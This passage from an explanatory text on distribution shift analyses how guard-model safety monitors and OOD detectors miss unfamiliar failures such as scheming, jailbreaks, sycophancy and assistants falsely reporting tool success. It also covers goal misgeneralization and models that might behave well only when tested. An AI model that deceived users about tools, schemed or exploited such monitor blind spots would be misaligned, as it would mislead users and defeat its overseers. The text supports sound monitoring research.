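The researchers set each guard model's threshold so that the model flagged 1% (about 22) of the 2,160 safe conversations from the training distribution. They then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the model flagged. The table gives the recall of three of the six guard models.

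| Test set | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 83.9% | 88.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 12.4% | 32.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 35.8% | 24.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 40.6% | 55.7% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 60.8% | 86.3% |

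If the loss is the share of failures missed, D is the recall in the first row minus the recall on the shifted set. For the Gemma model, D is 8.1 points on controlling responses, between 40 and 54 points on sycophancy, jailbreaks and scheming, and about 90 points on the two tool sets and insecure code.

Suppose the operator had set a margin of 10 points. On controlling responses, the Gemma model's D has a 95% interval of about 5.3 to 10.9 points, which includes the margin, so the result is undecided. For the larger Qwen model, D is 2.3 points and the whole interval is below the margin, so the same shift is mitigated. For the smallest Qwen model, D is 23.1 points, which is above the margin. A developer therefore can't assume that a verdict for one guard model holds for another, even if both were trained on the same conversations.

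The matches in the training data may partly explain even the favourable result for the large Qwen model. Controlling responses are also quite similar to ordinary harmful advice, and the training set contains many examples of that.

In the tool failures, by contrast, the assistant is polite and the request is usually harmless. The only sign of trouble may be that a tool returned an error and the assistant then reported success. Feng and colleagues attribute one such miss to the training data, in which tool calls always succeeded and had the label "safe", so the guard model learned the shortcut of treating all tool calls as safe.

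### Two measures of unfamiliarity

An OOD detector might catch a strange failure that the guard model classifies as safe. The best combination in the main results used two detectors, both built only from safe training conversations.

The first detector uses the *Mahalanobis distance*. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took the activations of the guard model's last layer at the end of each safe training conversation. They calculated the mean μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If h is the list for a new conversation, its distance from the safe training data is

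d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Suppose there are only two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A conversation with activations of 2 and 2 fits this pattern, and its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is about 2.1. A conversation with activations of 2 and −2 is just as far from the mean in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is about 8.9 because that combination is rare in the training data.

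The second detector uses *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model to predict safe training conversations one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model gives the i-th of n tokens a probability of pᵢ, based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where Σ now means a sum over the tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

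Because perplexity is an average, a few very surprising tokens have little effect on it in a long conversation. If every token in a 100-token text had a probability of 0.5, and five of them then dropped to 0.001, perplexity would rise only from 2 to 2.7. A text in which every token had a probability of 0.3 would have a higher perplexity, 3.3, despite having no very surprising tokens. The researchers saw roughly this pattern in individual conversations. Flattery runs through a whole response and raises the perplexity of many tokens, whereas a dishonest report about a tool may involve only a few.

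The study tested two other kinds of detector. The first was an ensemble of five guard models that used the highest harm score among them. It did slightly worse than a single guard model because the five usually agreed, even on unfamiliar conversations. The second was an instruction-tuned model that estimated its own uncertainty. This added 2.4 points to the Gemma guard model's average recall.

### Joining the scores

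The scores of a guard model and a detector are on different scales. Mahalanobis distances in the study were typically between 50 and 100, while the guard model's raw scores were much smaller. Feng and colleagues joined them with a weighted sum:

S_combined = S_guard + λ S_OOD

A larger λ gives unfamiliarity more influence. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, resetting the threshold for each value to keep false alarms on familiar safe conversations at 1%. To use both detectors, they put the two scores on a common scale and used the average as S_OOD.

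The next table shows the effect on the Gemma 2 9B guard model.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
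| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract reports this as a rise in recall from 39% to 45%, but both averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which are not OOD. Over the seven shifted sets alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. This improvement is slightly larger, but the combined monitor still misses about three in five of the unfamiliar failures.

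Nearly all of the improvement comes from failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. The detectors added 24 points on jailbreaks and 14 on scheming, but the monitor with both detectors still missed at least 97% of the conversations in the insecure code set and in each of the two tool sets. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, which the benchmark's creators run, lists a higher but still low recall of 17.4% for the Mahalanobis combination on missing tools.

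An operator who uses such a monitor therefore can't treat a lack of alarms as evidence that no new kind of failure is occurring. The average recall is also a poor forecast of the share of future failures the monitor would catch. It gives equal weight to seven kinds of failure the researchers selected, and replacing insecure code with another kind of harmful advice would probably raise it a lot. Some of the sets may also be easier to classify than real failures. For example, the scheming conversations contain a written statement of the harmful plan, which a real system might not provide.

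To find out why the Mahalanobis detector helped more on some sets than on others, the researchers reduced the activations of the largest Qwen guard model to two dimensions. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses lay near the same line. The tool and code conversations were further away and gained the most in relative terms, though from very low starting points. On insecure code, the Qwen model's recall rose from 0% to 3.2%.

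The guard model's activations worked better than the original base model's, with an average recall of 44.8% compared with 39.4%. This bears on the objection, described earlier, that a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its own classes. Training a network to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones does little to make it record whether a tool returned an error. The guard model may have done better because features learned for safety are useful for finding failures, even when they are a poor guide to novelty. The comparison used the same OOD test sets as the main results, so the 44.8% is slightly optimistic if the comparison determined which activations the researchers used.

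### The false alarms

The false-alarm rate of 1% applies to safe conversations like those in the training data. If a service handles a million of these a day, the monitor will raise 10,000 false alarms. If there are also 100 failures of unfamiliar kinds, in the same mix as the test sets, the combined monitor will catch about 39 of them, compared with 31 for the guard model alone.

At a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the benefit of the two detectors almost disappeared. Average recall over all eight sets was 33.7% for the guard model and 35.5% for the combination. At a rate of 2%, the figures were 44.1% and 50.2%. The Mahalanobis detector did better there without perplexity, reaching 56.3%.

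Safe but unfamiliar conversations are a much bigger problem. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding the perplexity detector raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, adding the Mahalanobis detector instead raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 97.8%. A monitor with so many false alarms would be unusable for Swahili speakers.

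The researchers then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector. False alarms fell to 7.6%, still more than seven times the intended 1%, and recall on the unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%. This repair needs little data, but an operator has to find each new kind of harmless input and check that it is harmless.

The guard model scored perfectly on 500 Swahili conversations, but all of them were safe, so a model that never flagged anything in Swahili would also have scored perfectly. Testing whether the shift of language is mitigated would require unsafe Swahili conversations.

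The other test sets have the opposite gap because they contain only failures. A detector that flagged every conversation with a tool call would score 100% on both tool sets, even though it could not distinguish honest tool use from dishonest. To rule this out, a tester would add conversations in which the assistant uses the same tools honestly, and others in which it answers the same coding requests with secure code.

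### Comparison with larger guard models

A developer could instead use the extra computing power to run a larger guard model. The study reports that adding OOD detection to a small guard model increases recall more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 36.7% with both detectors, while the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had 36.0% with no detector. Excluding the familiar conversations, the averages were 29.9% and 28.5%.

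The small model's lead comes mainly from scheming, where its recall was 43.3% compared with 24.8% for the large model. On controlling responses, it was 12 points behind. Part of the lead on scheming does not come from the detectors, since the small guard model already did better than the large one on scheming without them.

The result doesn't hold for Gemma. The smallest Gemma model had an average recall of 34.8% with both detectors, while the largest, with about 13 times as many parameters, had 40.4% with neither. Increasing model size also doesn't reliably improve recall. With both detectors, Gemma's recall fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. The researchers suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. For Qwen, recall with both detectors rose with each increase in size.

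### Whether the shift caused the misses

Feng and colleagues did not report a control model, so the new failures might simply be harder to recognise. They trained further guard models with some of the test sets added to the training data, but left out each model's results on the sets added to its training, because those tests would no longer be OOD. Calculating E requires those omitted results, measured on conversations held back from training.

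Some other results can partly replace them. For each test set, the researchers trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six test sets. If this model does much better on the remaining set than the model trained on the original data alone, a guard model of the same design can recognise that failure, and the set's difficulty cannot explain the whole drop. A true control model would probably do at least as well, so the improvement is a rough minimum for E. The table gives both quantities for Gemma 2 9B.

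| Test set | D | Improvement after adding the other six sets |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 53.7 points | 44.5 points |
| Hidden tool use | 88.0 points | 37.9 points |
| Missing tools | 90.2 points | 30.1 points |
| Jailbreaks | 44.5 points | 14.9 points |
| Extreme sycophancy | 40.9 points | 8.3 points |
| Controlling | 8.1 points | 5.8 points |
| Insecure code | 90.8 points | 1.9 points |

Scheming is the clearest case. Recall rose to 81.6% even though the training data included no scheming conversations from the test set, so the restricted training set must account for most of the original drop. With a margin of 10 points, this shift is unmitigated. The two tool-set shifts are probably unmitigated too, but the evidence is weaker. All the added conversations were failures, so after training on one tool set, the model may have learned to flag every tool call in the other. A proper control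 model would need safe tool calls in its training data as well as dishonest ones.

Jailbreaks, sycophancy and insecure code are undecided. For jailbreaks, a cautious interval around the improvement extends about 6 points either way and includes the margin. The improvements for sycophancy and insecure code are below the margin, but they are only lower bounds on E, which could be much larger.

Insecure code is the hardest case to interpret. None of the six guard models caught more than a tiny fraction of it. The flaws are detectable, since the judging model in the audit recognised the problem in 99.6% of the sampled conversations when given a description of it. But the guard models had learned "unsafe" from harmful answers to everyday requests, so applying that label to a badly written database query changes its meaning to some extent. To separate this change in meaning from unfamiliar content,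 a tester would have to state in advance that security flaws count as unsafe.

The base models are another limitation. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures are not OOD for the pretraining data, though they argue that a guard model learns which behaviour is unacceptable mainly from later training. The large drops still count as failures, but the large Qwen model's good result on controlling responses applies only to that base model after this fine-tuning.

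### Changes in what users ask

Safety failures are rare, and the researchers had to construct most of the MOOD conversations. Ordinary requests also change after a company releases a model, as new users arrive and existing ones find new uses for it. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied these changes with WildChat, a public record of volunteers' conversations with several OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024.

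They took the first request and response from each of about 479,000 English conversations and grouped these exchanges by time, user and place. The time split had 12 equal groups in date order, which they called months. The user split had eight groups, based on how early people had started using the service and how often they used it. The place split had nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo. They then fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 reference models, and tested them in 192 combinations of training and test group.

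The study's control models, which the researchers call oracles, were trained on data that included requests from the test group. The reference model and its control both answered 100 new requests from that group, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie.

Seegmiller and Preum also measured the size of each shift with MAUVE, a score that compares two collections of text. A score near 1 means the collections are very similar, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random samples of WildChat requests scored 0.96.

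| Shift | Combinations | MAUVE | Reference model lost | Tied | Reference model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 16% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 9% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 9% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the average share of comparisons that the reference model lost. An answer counts as a loss whether it is slightly less helpful than the control's or useless. The study therefore suggests that E is above zero in most combinations, but doesn't measure how large E is in terms of quality. It also doesn't report how well the reference models did on requests from their own groups, so D is unknown and the 192 shifts can't be classified as mitigated or unmitigated.

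The passage of time did the least harm, although the requests changed more over time than between user groups. The reference models' loss rate was only about 7 percentage points higher than their win rate. With 100 requests, the 95% interval for that gap is nearly 18 points either way, so a single combination would not show whether there was any harm. The average over all 64 combinations is much more precise, and the models tended to lose more often as the delay between training and testing grew.

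Part of the difference between the results for time and for user groups comes from the design of the controls. To test month 7, the researchers might train the reference model on months 0 to 3 and the control on months 0 to 7. About half of the control's data would come from the same months as the reference model's data, and only an eighth from month 7. For a user group, all of the control's data came from the group being tested. A control trained only on month 7 might have outperformed the reference model by more.

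The results for user groups and places are surprisingly lopsided for models with the same base, possibly because the controls learned the habits of particular people. The researchers removed repeated requests but found that frequent users often filled in the same template repeatedly. If one version of a template was in the control's training data and another was in the test, the control had trained on a near-copy of a test request. Some places may have a similar problem. Two of the printed examples from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sports teams, and could well come from one person. Dividing the people in each group between training and testing, rather than dividing their requests, would show how much of the advantage remains for new users from the same group.

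In the tests across places, the size of the shift did have some connection with the harm. Requests from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, and a model trained on one and tested on the other lost 77% of comparisons, below the average of 88%.

Perplexity barely rose with any of these changes. For user groups, it was no higher than for random samples, even though the reference models did worse in 87% of the comparisons. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the base models had seen so much text in pretraining that few requests had high perplexity. An operator relying on perplexity to detect a change of users would probably have missed it.

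## How varied training data makes some shifts harmless

A developer who finds an unmitigated shift can add examples of the shifted inputs to the training data. Varied training data can also help with kinds of input it doesn't include.

Varied training data has wider support, so fewer inputs require the model to extrapolate. It can also break the link between a shortcut and the right answer, so that using the shortcut no longer helps the model. A developer may need different data to widen support than to break a shortcut.

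### Covering more of the inputs

A low average error can hide a high error on rare inputs. The overall error is at least the share of night pictures times the error on them, so

e_night ≤ R_P / p_night

Suppose the road classifier misclassifies 1% of pictures from its training distribution. The table shows how high its error rate could be on pictures taken at night.

| Share of night pictures in training | Highest possible error at night |
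|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |

If 1% of the training pictures were taken at night, the classifier could have an overall error of 1% and still be wrong on every night picture. If 50% were taken at night, the same overall error would mean it was wrong on at most one night picture in 50. The real error at night will usually be lower than these limits, but only the 50% mix rules out a very high one.

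Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*. They show that training on the uniform distribution, which gives every input in a known range the same probability, leads to the lowest worst-case error across all test distributions that are spread widely enough over that range. The developer doesn't need to know which of these test distributions will occur.

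The proof assumes that the developer can reach the same error rate, below 50%, on any training distribution. This is often optimistic, because an evenly spread training set contains more unusual and difficult inputs. The theorem also doesn't account for models learning some patterns more readily than others. The guarantee weakens when the test data are narrow. If they are spread evenly over just 1% of the range, a model with a 1% error rate over the whole range could be wrong on all of them.

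Most developers can't sample inputs evenly, but they can give rare training examples more weight. Loukas and colleagues suggest a weight of 1/p(x) with an upper limit. Without the limit, a night picture with probability 0.001 would get a weight of 1,000, and a few badly labelled rare examples could dominate training.

### Breaking a shortcut

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs, which are equally common. The animal's shape, as the classifier detects it, indicates the right answer in 85% of pictures. The background indicates the right answer in 95%, because most of the cats are indoors and most of the dogs are outdoors. The two cues are independent given the animal.

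When the background and the shape suggest the same animal, the best classifier picks that animal. When they disagree, the background is right more often. It is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of all pictures, while the shape is right and the background wrong in 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25%. The best classifier therefore always follows the background and scores 95%. If the new pictures reverse the link, so that 95% of the dogs are indoors and 95% of the cats are outdoors, the same classifier scores 5%.

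The developer now gives a share r of the training pictures a random background. Half of these backgrounds will still match the animal by chance, so the background points to the right answer in a share

0.95(1 − r) + 0.5r = 0.95 − 0.45r

of the training pictures. The shape becomes the better cue when this falls below 0.85, which requires r > 0.10/0.45, or about 22.2%.

| Pictures with a random background | Background right in training | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with backgrounds reversed |
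|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 95% | 5% |
| 20% | 86% | 95% | 5% |
| 25% | 83.75% | 85% | 85% |
| 100% | 50% | 85% | 85% |

Randomising up to 20% of the pictures makes no difference to the best classifier, but randomising slightly more changes its behaviour completely. A developer who tried 10%, saw no improvement and gave up would wrongly conclude that varied training data does not help.

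The change also lowers accuracy on the original pictures by 10 points. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the link will fail in use. If a share s of future pictures have reversed backgrounds, the background classifier's accuracy is 0.95 − 0.9s, which is below 0.85 when s exceeds 0.111. When s is smaller than that, the change lowers average accuracy but still avoids a near-total failure on the reversed pictures.

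If the background is right with probability b and the true cue with probability t, the threshold is

r > (b − t)/(b − 0.5)

If the true cue is right 94% of the time, 2.2% of backgrounds would need to be random. If it is right only 60% of the time, about 78% would. Better photographs might then be a more practical solution, since they would make the true cue easier to use. These figures are for the best possible classifier. A real network may still rely on the background even when the share of random backgrounds is above the threshold, if backgrounds are easier to learn.

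### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Both mechanisms have a counterpart in the way researchers classify shifts. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues look at features that don't determine the right answer, such as lighting or background. *Diversity shift* comes from values of such a feature that occur in only one of the two distributions. *Correlation shift* comes from values that occur in both, but with a different relation to the answer. For a feature z with separate values, the definitions are

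diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values found in only one distribution

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over values found in both

Here p refers to the training distribution, q to the test distribution and y to the answer. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

If a road classifier trains only on day pictures and half the test pictures were taken at night, the diversity shift is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. The correlation shift is zero if pedestrians are equally common in day pictures from both sets. Adding night pictures to the training data reduces the diversity shift to zero.

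The cats and dogs example is the opposite case. No background is new, so the diversity shift is zero, but reversing the link between animal and background produces a correlation shift of 0.9. Giving 25% of the training pictures random backgrounds lowers the correlation shift only to about 0.79, but D falls from 90 points to zero, so the remaining shift no longer affects the classifier.

Ye and colleagues estimated both quantities for several image datasets and found that most had mainly one kind of shift. Camelyon17's tumour images had mostly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour correlates with its label in training and the correlation reverses in the test set, had mostly correlation shift. They also found some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer test set whose images look almost the same as ImageNet's to people.

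The researchers then compared standard training with 15 methods designed for OOD data. Three methods ranked above standard training on the datasets with diversity shift, and two others did so on those with correlation shift. Most of the differences were small, but on Colored MNIST standard training scored 29.9% and the best method scored 60.2%.

This suggests that a developer should identify the kind of shift before choosing a remedy, but more recent evidence makes the division look less strict. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, evaluated over 100,000 models on 168 pairs of training and test sets, some of which combined a new style with a broken shortcut. Combined shifts usually did more harm than single ones. Models that performed better under one shift tended to perform better under others, and simple hand-designed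 alterations to the training images gave the best overall results. These alterations are an easy way to add variety, so they are a sensible first attempt even if the developer doesn't yet know the kind of shift.

### Moving the coin

The CoinRun agent, which ran to the right-hand wall instead of collecting the coin, had learned a shortcut of this kind. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and went to the end of the level. Larger shares reduced it further.

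This is far below the 22% in the cats and dogs example. In the standard levels, going right and going to the coin both succeed every time, so b and t are both 1 and the threshold is zero. Any level with a moved coin then gives an advantage to an agent that looks for the coin.

The original training data were already varied. The game generates a new layout for each level, with different obstacles and enemies, which helped the agent learn to jump and dodge. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent could not have learned from any number of these levels whether the goal was to reach the coin or the end.

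The added variety doesn't have to cover every position. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the experimenters spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level during training. The agent then handled coins anywhere in the level, so the shift had become harmless even though positions in the other 80% were still outside the support of the training data.

A small change to the training data isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

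Success in these experiments has to be measured carefully because an agent can pick up a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with coins on the right still collected 59.13% of the coins in test levels with moved coins. But it beat a simple baseline that just moved and jumped to the right by only 3.63%, which could be due to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

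#### Finding the informative levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose the reward runs from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Pursuing the wrong goal then lowers an agent's average reward by at most α. If training stops at any agent within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. With 1% informative levels and a tolerance of 0.02, an agent that ignores the cheese in all of those levels would still be within the tolerance.

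To fix this, they choose levels by *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward on a level and the best reward possible there. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the training procedure selects more of those levels until the agent changes its behaviour. The developer doesn't have to identify the shortcut in advance. In the ideal version, the final agent comes within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of levels.

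The guarantee covers only levels that the procedure can produce. If the level generator always puts the cheese in the corner, a corner-seeking agent has zero regret, and the method cannot find a level that would correct it. The guarantee also requires the reward to be correct on the unusual levels. In experiments, current regret-based methods prevented the wrong goal more reliably than training on randomly chosen levels, but they also sometimes failed.

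### The source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP differed from earlier image classifiers in several ways that could explain its success on unfamiliar images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible explanations: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the training loss.

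They measured *effective robustness*, a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy expected of a standard ImageNet model with the same score on familiar data. This keeps a model from looking robust just because it makes fewer mistakes everywhere. Earlier studies had shown that training on a random part of ImageNet lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence that the number of images isn't the explanation.

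To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs and text, and a standard classifier on the same photographs with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, well below that of the original CLIP.

The researchers then trained models on a more varied collection of almost 15 million Flickr images. A CLIP model trained on the images and their captions scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on shifted test sets. A second model was trained first on the images alone and then on class labels, which the researchers assigned by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the prompts and training losses also made little difference, so the researchers concluded that the more diverse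 training images were the main cause of the robustness.

The experiments give stronger evidence that the choice of images matters than that diversity is the reason. ImageNet and the Flickr collection also differ in many other ways, including which objects appear and how people photographed them. The LAION-Natural experiments support the idea that diversity matters, since CLIP did much worse on renditions after training without them. But those experiments removed the renditions themselves, so they don't show whether images in other styles could replace them.

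Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They started with natural images and added chosen combinations of clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches, while keeping the training sets comparable in size. The table gives accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
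|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
| Natural images and all styles except sketches | 30.1% |
| Natural images, all other styles, and sketches of the tested classes and others | 44.3% |

The other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points, even though the added data contained no labelled sketches. The last model, which is similar to a control model, was still 14.2 points more accurate. By this estimate, varied styles removed less than half of the excess loss. With a margin of 10 points, the shift would remain unmitigated if D also exceeded that margin.

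The choice of styles also mattered. When the researchers added them one at a time, some improved accuracy a lot, some improved it a little and some slightly reduced it. Quick drawings remained too difficult even for models trained on every other style. Kempf and colleagues found that these drawings shared few internal features with the other images, which would explain why training on paintings and clip art didn't carry over to them.

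They found that both standard classifiers and CLIP became more robust when trained on more styles, but CLIP consistently did better. By contrast, Fang and colleagues had found almost no advantage from captions when the images were identical. The two studies used different data and tests, so the contribution of captions remains less certain than that of the images.

### What pretraining can provide

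Pretraining exposes a model to very varied data. According to *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, this makes the model robust to the first mechanism, even after fine-tuning on narrow data, but not to the second.

Suppose a small classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ measures darkness and is zero in every fine-tuning picture. Fine-tuning adjusts w₁ to fit the data but can't change w₂, because w₂ is always multiplied by zero and so has no effect on the loss. At night, x₂ is no longer zero, so the score depends on the value w₂ had after pretraining, and the shift can be harmless if that value is good.

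Fine-tuning moves w₁ to the value that best fits the fine-tuning data, whatever value it inherited. If a shortcut improves the fit to those data, the classifier learns the shortcut. The paper proves this for logistic regression with any number of features, provided the loss has a minimum and training reaches it.

Neural networks are more complicated, so the researchers altered ImageNet in four ways to test the idea. Two alterations stayed within the support of the training data. One linked a colour tint to the class in training but not in the test, and the other changed how often each class appeared. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to either. The other two, random tints and upside-down pictures, were new to the fine-tuning data, and pretraining helped substantially with both.

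Tests on natural shifts gave similar results. The researchers evaluated 55 pretrained models on ImageNet-V2, including one with a billion parameters trained on two billion images paired with text. The highest effective robustness was 1.8 points. Several of these models gained much more on sketches. A larger base model is therefore unlikely to fix a shortcut in the developer's own data.

A small set of well-chosen examples can be more effective than a large dataset. In CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use sex as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole set gave little effective robustness. The researchers then took 32 photographs of women and made a copy of each with only the hair colour changed. Fine-tuning on these 64 images gave high overall accuracy and much better accuracy on the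 worst of the four groups defined by sex and hair colour.

The 64 images included no men, so the data were less varied in most respects than CelebA. The images worked because hair colour was the only thing that differed consistently between the blond and non-blond ones. Pretraining helped the model extend what it had learned to men. A model trained from scratch needed many more edited images to reach similar accuracy.

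### When more data do not help

Adding a second data source can create a shortcut that neither source has on its own. Suppose one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia in 5% of cases and another's in 95%, and each hospital's scanner leaves its own mark. At either hospital alone, the mark is on every X-ray, so it doesn't help predict the diagnosis. If the developer combines 1,000 X-rays from each, the mark predicts the diagnosis correctly 95% of the time. A model that learns to rely on the mark will fail when the second hospital's scanner moves to a clinic where most patients are healthy.

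*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) calls a change in the link between source and label *provenance shift*. In its comparison of methods, removing the link from the training data remained a strong baseline. The developer could do this by keeping 50 ill and 50 healthy patients from each of the two hospitals. But this leaves only 200 of the 2,000 X-rays, so collecting more of the rare cases would be better if time and money allow.

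Kempf and colleagues found a similar problem with partial coverage. Adding sketches of some classes to an otherwise varied training set lowered accuracy on sketches of the remaining classes from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes that had sketches in the training set. When they instead added sketches of objects that weren't possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. These sketches came from another collection, which may account for part of the increase, but the improvement fits their explanation. A developer who adds night pictures should likewise include some with pedestrians and some without.

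Varied inputs also can't prevent failure under concept shift, where the rule for labelling inputs changes. A model trained on a million different questions about football in 2022 will still give the old answer about Messi's team, because every relevant training example supports it. The theorem about uniform training data and the definitions of diversity and correlation shift don't apply here, because they all assume that the rule stays fixed.

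*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested two simple repairs on data in which the relation between features and labels had changed over time. The first gave the model an extra input identifying each example's context, and the second rescaled the features using statistics from the training context. Neither restored performance. A model with no labelled examples from a new period can't use an extra input identifying that period to learn how the relation has changed.

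### Broader training for alignment

Developers of language models also want good behaviour to extend beyond the situations they train on. OpenAI tried to encourage this with *midtraining*, a stage between general pretraining and final training, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers made three versions of a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, one on the same number about systems that choose to behave badly, and one on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

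The documents took many forms, including news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and film plots. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the version trained on good behaviour did best, as expected, followed by the version without extra documents and then the version trained on bad behaviour. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook on AI safety, which were slightly less similar to the documents.

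In conversations, the difference between good and bad examples largely disappeared. Both versions trained with extra documents did as well as or better than the version without them, and on one benchmark the version trained on bad behaviour did best. OpenAI suggests that the extra documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, whether the AI systems in them behaved well or badly. In agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks through a series of actions, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

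These results are preliminary and cover one model and one collection of documents, and safety training might have changed them. But they show why a good result on questions similar to the training documents is weak evidence about less similar tasks. The documents varied in genre and plot, but all were texts about AI systems, whereas the agentic tests required the model to act.

One proposal is to broaden alignment training to include the serious decisions that concern developers most, such as whether an AI system accepts human control or how it reasons about its own goals. Developers would also vary the setting, length and details of each scenario, so that good behaviour doesn't become tied to a particular format. These additions could make up a small part of training, which would limit the cost.

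If every artificial training scenario looks like a test, a model may learn to behave well only during tests, because that fits the data as well as behaving well everywhere. This is the same problem as in CoinRun, and more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't solve it. OpenAI raises the related possibility that midtraining might improve scores by making models better at recognising evaluations. Developers would need realistic scenarios, which are harder to produce, to tell this apart from a real improvement in behaviour.

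### The need for a fresh test

Broader training also complicates testing. Once the car maker adds night pictures to the training data, night is part of the reference distribution. A test on other night pictures then shows whether the classifier has learned to handle night, but no longer shows how it handles unfamiliar conditions. The car maker needs another shifted set for that, such as pictures taken in snow.

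The same applies to alignment. Suppose a developer finds that a model deceives users about failed tools, adds examples of honest reports to the training data, and finds no deception on a held-back part of the same test. This is good evidence that the training fixed this failure, but little evidence about whether the model will fail in other, unforeseen ways. Feng and colleagues restricted the MOOD training set to avoid this problem.

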